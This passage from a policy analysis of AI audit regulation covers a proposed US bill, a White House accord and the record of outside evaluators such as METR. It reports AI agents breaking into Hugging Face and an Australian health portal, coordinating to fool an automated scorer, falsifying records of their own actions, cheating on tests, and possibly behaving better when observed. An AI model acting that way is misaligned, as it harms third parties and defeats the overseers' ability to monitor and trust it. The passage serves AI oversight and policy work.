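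The confidentiality rules are less helpful, because they would let a developer make the auditor work on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but an auditor who leaves without notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes. For the verification organizations, the bill allows only "narrowly tailored" restrictions, and it would be easy to apply the same limit to audits.

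The developer would publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The text is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary would get an unredacted copy. The audit clause provides for a redacted copy, but the general clause on redactions requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it has redacted. The Attorney General would get only the redacted version under either clause.

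### How verification organizations would work

The bill's more original provision would require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organization to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The annual auditor would check only whether the developer kept its promises.

These organizations would need a federal licence. An applicant would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate. Panels of experts in particular risks would advise on these decisions.

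The Under Secretary would have to revoke an organization's licence if it stopped following its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The organization could also lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This exception would give the organization a strong reason to report problems in writing.

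The developer would still choose which licensed organization to hire. The developer would have to give that organization access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request, and the report would have to describe any material limit on access. The rules would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give its model one attempt at each task in a set of hacking tests. Its testers do this, and the model solves 20 percent of the tasks. The annual auditor finds that the developer kept its promise. The verification organization decides that one attempt is too few, asks to use the model, gives it ten attempts at each task and finds that it solves 89 percent.

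On 1 March the organization sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. By 15 March the developer must say how it will respond. Within another week the organization gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report.

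Organizations would have to report at least every six months, and sooner if the risks warranted it. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, they would have to report it within seven days. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce a finding or after a serious incident. The 2023 order did not give officials a comparable way to get a doubtful test repeated.

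The assessment schedule is not tied to model releases. A developer assessed in January and July could release a new model in March, and the organization might not examine it closely until after that. The developer also has no express duty to adopt the recommended corrections, although the Under Secretary's rules must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

The non-profit Fathom welcomed the bill, but it was judging its own proposal, since it developed the idea of independent verification and promotes it across the country. Fathom says it takes no donations from corporations, including the leading AI developers, so it has no obvious financial reason to favour them.

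### How safe is safe enough

The verification organization would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This standard could permit a lot of danger. Imagine a model with a 1 percent chance of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, and value each life at $10 million:

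0.01 × 10,000 × $10 million = $1 billion

If the model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion, they are twenty times the expected harm, and the model could pass. Most people would probably still want the developer to reduce a 1 percent chance of 10,000 deaths before release, especially if the fix were cheap.

Weighing benefits against harm is normal in regulation, and a standard that ignored benefits could forbid useful models over very small risks. But this approach requires a safety assessor to forecast a model's economic value, probably from the developer's own estimates. It would also allow the most profitable models the most risk. The Under Secretary could reduce the problem by writing strict minimum requirements for assessments.

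### Penalties and emergency orders

A developer that broke the rules on audits or verification would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Refusing access for a year could cost up to $365 million. That is more than a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which averages about $1.7 billion.

The verification organizations would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. If a model wrecked a power grid, the grid's owner could not sue the organization that had approved the model's safeguards, even if the organization had lied. Some protection is reasonable, since few small firms would risk a billion-dollar claim for an assessor's fee. But this much protection seems excessive,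 and it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main deterrent to misconduct.

An organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Wilfully disobeying either order could mean ten years in prison. This process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

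### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It would not affect state laws that protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, or apply to companies generally. The bill's override of state laws has no expiry date, whereas the June draft's would have lasted three years.

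The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, although the word "new" could be read to spare existing laws. The clause would therefore replace the only audit that any state now requires of frontier developers. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal rules by opting in to receive the reports and suing developers that broke them.

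The bill could leave a gap between the end of state rules and the start of federal ones. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the ban on state laws would apply at once, since the clause sets no later date. Large developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. In the meantime, California could not enforce its current framework rules, and the Illinois audits due to begin in January 2028 would not happen. Verification would start even later, up to a year after the first organization able to take on a client was licensed. Congress could close the gap by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement starts.

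### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating a different, confidential bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

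Dropping the licence would let more evaluators start work quickly, and it would keep a politically appointed official from deciding who may criticise a company. But no official would check an evaluator's competence or independence before a developer hired it. In an emergency, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court first, and the model would stay in use in the meantime.

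### The bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, sought unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, a faster route that any one senator could block. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner promised to keep trying but expected Congress not to return until after the 3 November elections.

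Cruz was working on a competing bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune. According to Semafor, that bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. This may explain why Cruz would not let Warner's bill through without a debate. Klobuchar agreed with Warner at least on the urgency, saying that Congress needed "to act now and not wait".

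Warner had already proposed a different measure in July, the Secure AI Act, which would force developers to give the government access to their most capable models. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that officials could test a model but could not block its release or make the developer fix anything. The act would remove the need for developers' consent, which limited the US AI Safety Institute and still limits its successor, CAISI. But access to a model would not show whether its developer had described its own tests honestly.

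Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In mid-September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill. Two weeks later, on the day of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

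### The September accord

That same day, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the voluntary commitments of 2023, did not sign.

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies agreed to establish "robust internal controls", work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether those controls are effective, and set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. The fourth layer appears to be the internal audit team.

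Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can break it without legal consequences. The accord leaves room for legal requirements later: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which signed the accord, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled. The outsiders whom Rugaber and colleagues interviewed were also divided. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the recent hacking incidents, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability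 and regulation instead. The reporters noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

### The deadlines set in December

The accord originally had no dates. The administration created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

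The task force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on a timetable, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

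The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible priority after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it is much narrower than the 2023 order's list of dangers.

The deadlines are in an odd order. A company is due to hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so it may hire someone to check controls it has not yet defined. The board committee may then meet before the auditor has found anything. As Stan points out, there is also no deadline for the auditor to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, announce that it had met its commitment, and receive the first report in 2028.

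Still, these dates are useful because by New Year's Day anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### The accord and the 2023 order compared

| | 2023 order | September 2026 accord | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for reporting | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both for wilfully refusing to answer | None | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
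| Does an outsider check? | Not required; officials could inspect records | Yes, an external auditor assesses internal controls | Yes, an annual auditor, plus a licensed organization for the largest developers |
| Who picks the auditor? | Not applicable | The company | The company, from licensed organizations in the case of verification |
| Who sees the result? | The Commerce Department, in confidence | The company's board committee | The government, and the public with redactions |

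The accord includes the outside auditor that critics of the 2023 order wanted, but it lacks the order's legal force and its duty to inform the government. Which approach is better depends on the kind of failure. A company that is honestly mistaken about whether its controls work would probably learn more from a good auditor than from filling in a Commerce Department survey, but a subpoena is a greater threat to a company that wants to hide something.

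Suppose a developer's model escapes from a test environment in March 2027 and the staff play it down. Under the order, officials could have demanded the logs and questioned the staff under oath, if they had known to ask. Under the accord, the auditor might find the logs without a tip, if its contract covers them. It would then report to the board committee, but the accord's published steps don't require the committee to tell the government or the public.

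## Have outside evaluators found what developers missed or left out?

Outside evaluators have several times found problems that developers missed or left out. Most of these findings concern weak evidence or omissions in a developer's case for safety, and evaluators have rarely rejected the developer's overall conclusion. Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and from OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies that gave it access.

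An outside check is useful if it finds a fact the developer did not know, reveals one the developer knew but did not report, or leads to a different judgement of the same facts. An evaluator might get a model to break into a system it had failed to break into in the developer's own tests, or notice that a bad result is missing from the public report. Agreement is also useful, but a careless evaluator can agree with a developer as easily as a careful one. The US and UK institutes' joint tests of 2024 do little to show whether developers missed or left out anything, because the institutes did not check what the developers had said about their own tests.

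### Why the published cases are a selected sample

Developers choose which outside evaluators get access to their unreleased or closed models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them, and the developer was always OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need the developers' permission. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free use of their models.

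Developers also influence what the public gets to read. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the exercise, any company could have dropped out silently, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. Readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left.

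This can make serious problems look much rarer than they are. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews and find serious problems in eight, and developers block publication of six of those eight. The public sees 14 reviews, two of which (14 percent) report serious problems, although evaluators found them in 40 percent of all reviews. Published cases can therefore show that outsiders sometimes find problems, but not how often.

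### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first one METR reviewed covered sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would misbehave in ways that contributed to a later disaster. METR received an unredacted draft on 20 August 2025 and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on 28 October. The reviewers used documents, written questions, calls with Anthropic staff and METR's earlier tests of the models.

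METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned the model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for writing them down, it may learn to hide them instead. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

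This is the clearest published case of an outsider helping a developer discover its own mistake. METR did it by knowing what to ask and following up, without needing to run the model.

METR had more trouble checking whether the answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the company's answers. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

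An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. The final version listed nine minor and three significant issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the earlier ones. METR agreed that the risk was low. Brundage and colleagues appear to have counted this review among the first audits.

In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But it pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more. It also worried that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

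METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows that Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions and told METR about faults in one experiment. The faults had probably made the model look better at secretly carrying out suspicious tasks than it was. Correcting them helped Anthropic's case but also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered faults in the other experiments.

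METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", a minor error that favoured the company. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation supported it.

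### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The sharpest disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold for this in the company's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

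In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version it showed METR. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

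Progress that used to take a year takes about 182 days at a factor of 2 and about 185 days at a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure research progress to within three days, so "not yet" sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Brinsa adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had seen doubts that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and it judged the evidence differently.

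Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. They also acknowledged that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

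The terms varied even within a single Anthropic report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report, using only the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

### METR's tests of OpenAI's models

METR's tests of OpenAI's models before 2026 mostly supported the company's decisions. In November 2025, for example, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for programming. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for this model, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, which fitted the existing trend. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones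 with regard to automating AI research or spreading by itself. This supported OpenAI's decision to release it, although OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post.

The next example is much less reassuring. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

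| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

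METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because the model cheated fairly openly and OpenAI had noticed incidents and shared them. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. It published this on 26 June, twelve days before OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

This does not show that METR was wrong about GPT-5.6 Sol, since a different model was responsible for most of the attack. But the activities leading up to the breach had begun in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so METR praised OpenAI's monitoring after they had started. METR had warned in the same post that only deep access to a company's systems could show whether models were learning to evade its monitors, and had told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

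### The Hugging Face investigation

After the break-in, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at its offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test that unintentionally included some impossible tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

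Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, although all the ones the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot.

The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI had first planned a two-day stay and began by supplying about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300, and they substantially revised their report. Until the third visit, they had mistaken one agent's name for a stage of a project.

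Three people could not read all this in six days. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and a million tokens takes 50 hours to read at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the records, even though the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of AI use for free.

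The assistant was unreliable. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and its summaries often repeated the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

It is hard to tell whether the three investigators found anything that OpenAI would have missed, because OpenAI's own investigation was still under way and drew on theirs. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The three investigators did add a detailed public account by people whom OpenAI did not pay. However, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had more than 100.

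OpenAI acknowledged that earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The investigators had agreed not to examine the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's response or the company's safeguards, where an auditor would normally want to start.

The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this risk influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions.

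### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. The models were already on sale, so neither company had to finish before a launch.

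The Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but their safeguards were easier to bypass than those of o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which avoided mistakes but made them less useful. VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that Anthropic, in turn, found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were willing to cooperate with misuse.

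Some results are more believable because they went against the tester's own commercial interest. Anthropic, for example, judged OpenAI's o3 to be better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. The two companies were also not on friendly terms. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month the results appeared, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

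The exercise is weaker evidence that developers miss things. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities, and that its own tests had already shown similar strengths in its reasoning models. However, it valued Anthropic's scenarios in less familiar areas, such as whistleblowing by a model. A company has an obvious reason to say it already knew about its problems, and outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had.

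Outside testers make mistakes too. In one scenario, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for errors by its automated grader. A separate set of test conversations came from earlier attempts to trick OpenAI's models, so it could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. If OpenAI had published raw scores without these explanations, readers would have drawn the wrong conclusions about a competitor.

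There is also some evidence that a developer's own staff may see unusually good behaviour from its models. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 experiment by the non-profit laboratory Transluce. Its researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was supposedly talking to. The model's answers tended to be more cautious when that person was an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average, and a model that recognises a professional evaluator might behave just as carefully.

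### What eight companies allowed before release

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison of outside testing covered one model from each of eight companies and showed how unusual OpenAI and Anthropic were.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Could testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not stated | After company review |
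| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named groups, including METR and CAISI | Two to three weeks | After company review; freely if they tested the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Three to five weeks | Not stated; Google's staff wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than five weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not stated | Freely, after release |
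| Meta, Llama 4 | None mentioned | – | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None mentioned | – | – |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | – | – |

Much of this information came from the companies' own documents and survey answers, so even the comparison of outside testing depends partly on self-reporting. xAI reported giving testers the longest access but did not name them, so nobody could ask them about it. OpenAI named the most testers and gave some of them a version without safeguards, but its longest access period was shorter than the EU code's example of 20 business days.

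OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 also finished only after its staff were already using the model widely inside the company, whereas xAI and Z.ai reported finishing theirs before wide internal use. The timing seemed minor in 2025 but looks more important now that an internal model has attacked another company. Access has since improved at Anthropic, at least, where METR's 2026 assessment of the company's research went much deeper than a test of a single model.

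### The record of self-reporting

Developers have disclosed many embarrassing failures of their own. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on a large body of contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report.

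Outsiders do not know how many incidents there were, so they cannot tell whether OpenAI's 19 cases are nearly all of them or a small fraction. Most of the 19 dated from May or June, so the public learned of some of them months later.

Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months. METR completed two reviews of the company's sabotage reports in that time, but neither dealt with biological weapons, so neither was likely to find the gap. An auditor whose job included the filters could have found it by comparing the log of conversations with the log of filter checks, a routine test that requires no knowledge of biology.

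The strongest case against relying on self-reporting is a breach in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". OpenAI should have told the government in June if it knew of the breach then, and its monitoring had failed if it did not. Either way, the people responsible for the portal could not respond for about three months.

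An annual audit might not have been faster. Requiring the company to report incidents within days would address the delay more directly, and an auditor could then check whether it had reported every incident in its logs.

### What this suggests about audits under the 2023 order

METR's most useful corrections at Anthropic came from reading documents and asking follow-up questions. The Commerce Department already had the power to do both. But it would also have needed people who knew to ask about pressure on the chain of thought, and probably few government employees did in 2023.

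The order had one advantage over the EU's rules because it also applied to models still in development. The EU's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model mainly responsible for the July attack, as The Next Web points out. An audit requirement attached to the order could have covered an internal prototype that met the order's definition.

It is much harder to say how a compulsory audit would have gone at an unwilling company. Anthropic revisited its own answer when METR questioned it, and OpenAI invited its investigators back twice. A company forced into an audit might have answered only the exact questions asked, and through its lawyers. But an auditor might also have found more to correct at a company that had never let outside evaluators in.

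These cases also don't show that audits in 2023 or 2024 would have prevented any harm. None of the published reviews led a developer to withdraw a model. In four of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, from 2025 to November 2026, METR accepted the company's view that the risk was low but found faults in the evidence or reasoning each time. Judging by these reviews, an early audit requirement would probably have made developers' reports more accurate, at least at the companies most willing to be corrected, without changing many release decisions.

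## What makes an auditor independent and an audit informative?

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to please it. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state where heavily polluting plants have had to hire outside auditors since 1996. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

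Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's readings, even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent their readings to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably selling readings they had never taken.

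### The Gujarat experiment

The experiment covered 473 plants, and 240 of them kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
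- in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate 35,000.

The researchers also ordered surprise repeat checks at some plants under the old system, to see how honest ordinary audits were. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. In the repeat checks, 59 percent did. Auditors had reported 73 percent of readings as just under the limit, compared with 19 percent in the repeat checks. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

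The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants that they had not chosen and that did not pay them. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties for plants that emitted many times the legal limit, so other plants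 had little to fear from an honest report.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers can shop for a lenient auditor, as textile plants can. The Illinois act and the White House accord both let developers choose their auditors, although the Illinois act rules out certain conflicts of interest. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose than a small firm in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in markets with few auditors, but add that even very concentrated US markets have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

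The researchers made all the changes together, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still skip the measurements. An auditor who faced checks but was not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency. Lawmakers should not expect an 80 percent improvement from a law that only sets up a central fund for AI audits.

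Repeat checks work best when there are many readings to check. If inspectors repeat a fifth of all readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance that at least one of them will be checked (1 − 0.8^10). At that rate, an AI auditor with one client and one report a year would face a check about once every five years. It would be better for a second team to rerun a fifth of the tests within every audit. Repeat checks suit AI better than factories, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that the auditor tested, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

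Random assignment is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had about 40 audit firms to draw from. AI has a handful of serious evaluators, and some of them specialise in a single danger. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors have to put this much work into learning about a client.

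The largest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. No law sets a comparable limit on the danger of an AI model. More honest AI audits would give officials better information, but the Gujarat results suggest that developers will change their behaviour mainly where a bad report has consequences.

### Who else could pay, and other kinds of dependence

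Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to payment by the audited company: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They see particular promise in insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they acknowledge little evidence on these alternatives and do not recommend one. Insurers would also have less reason to pay for tests of catastrophes that their policies exclude.

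Where the developer still pays the auditor, other fields commonly limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven equally large clients to stay under 15 percent, but only six companies signed the White House accord, so Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit, or audit firms with other business. They also want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team would only have to disclose their shares, because excluding every expert who owns some could leave too few.

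An evaluator that refuses payment from a developer still needs its permission to see an unreleased model. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that the group does not depend much on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. This gives the group more freedom to criticise developers, but evaluators without such relationships usually have less access.

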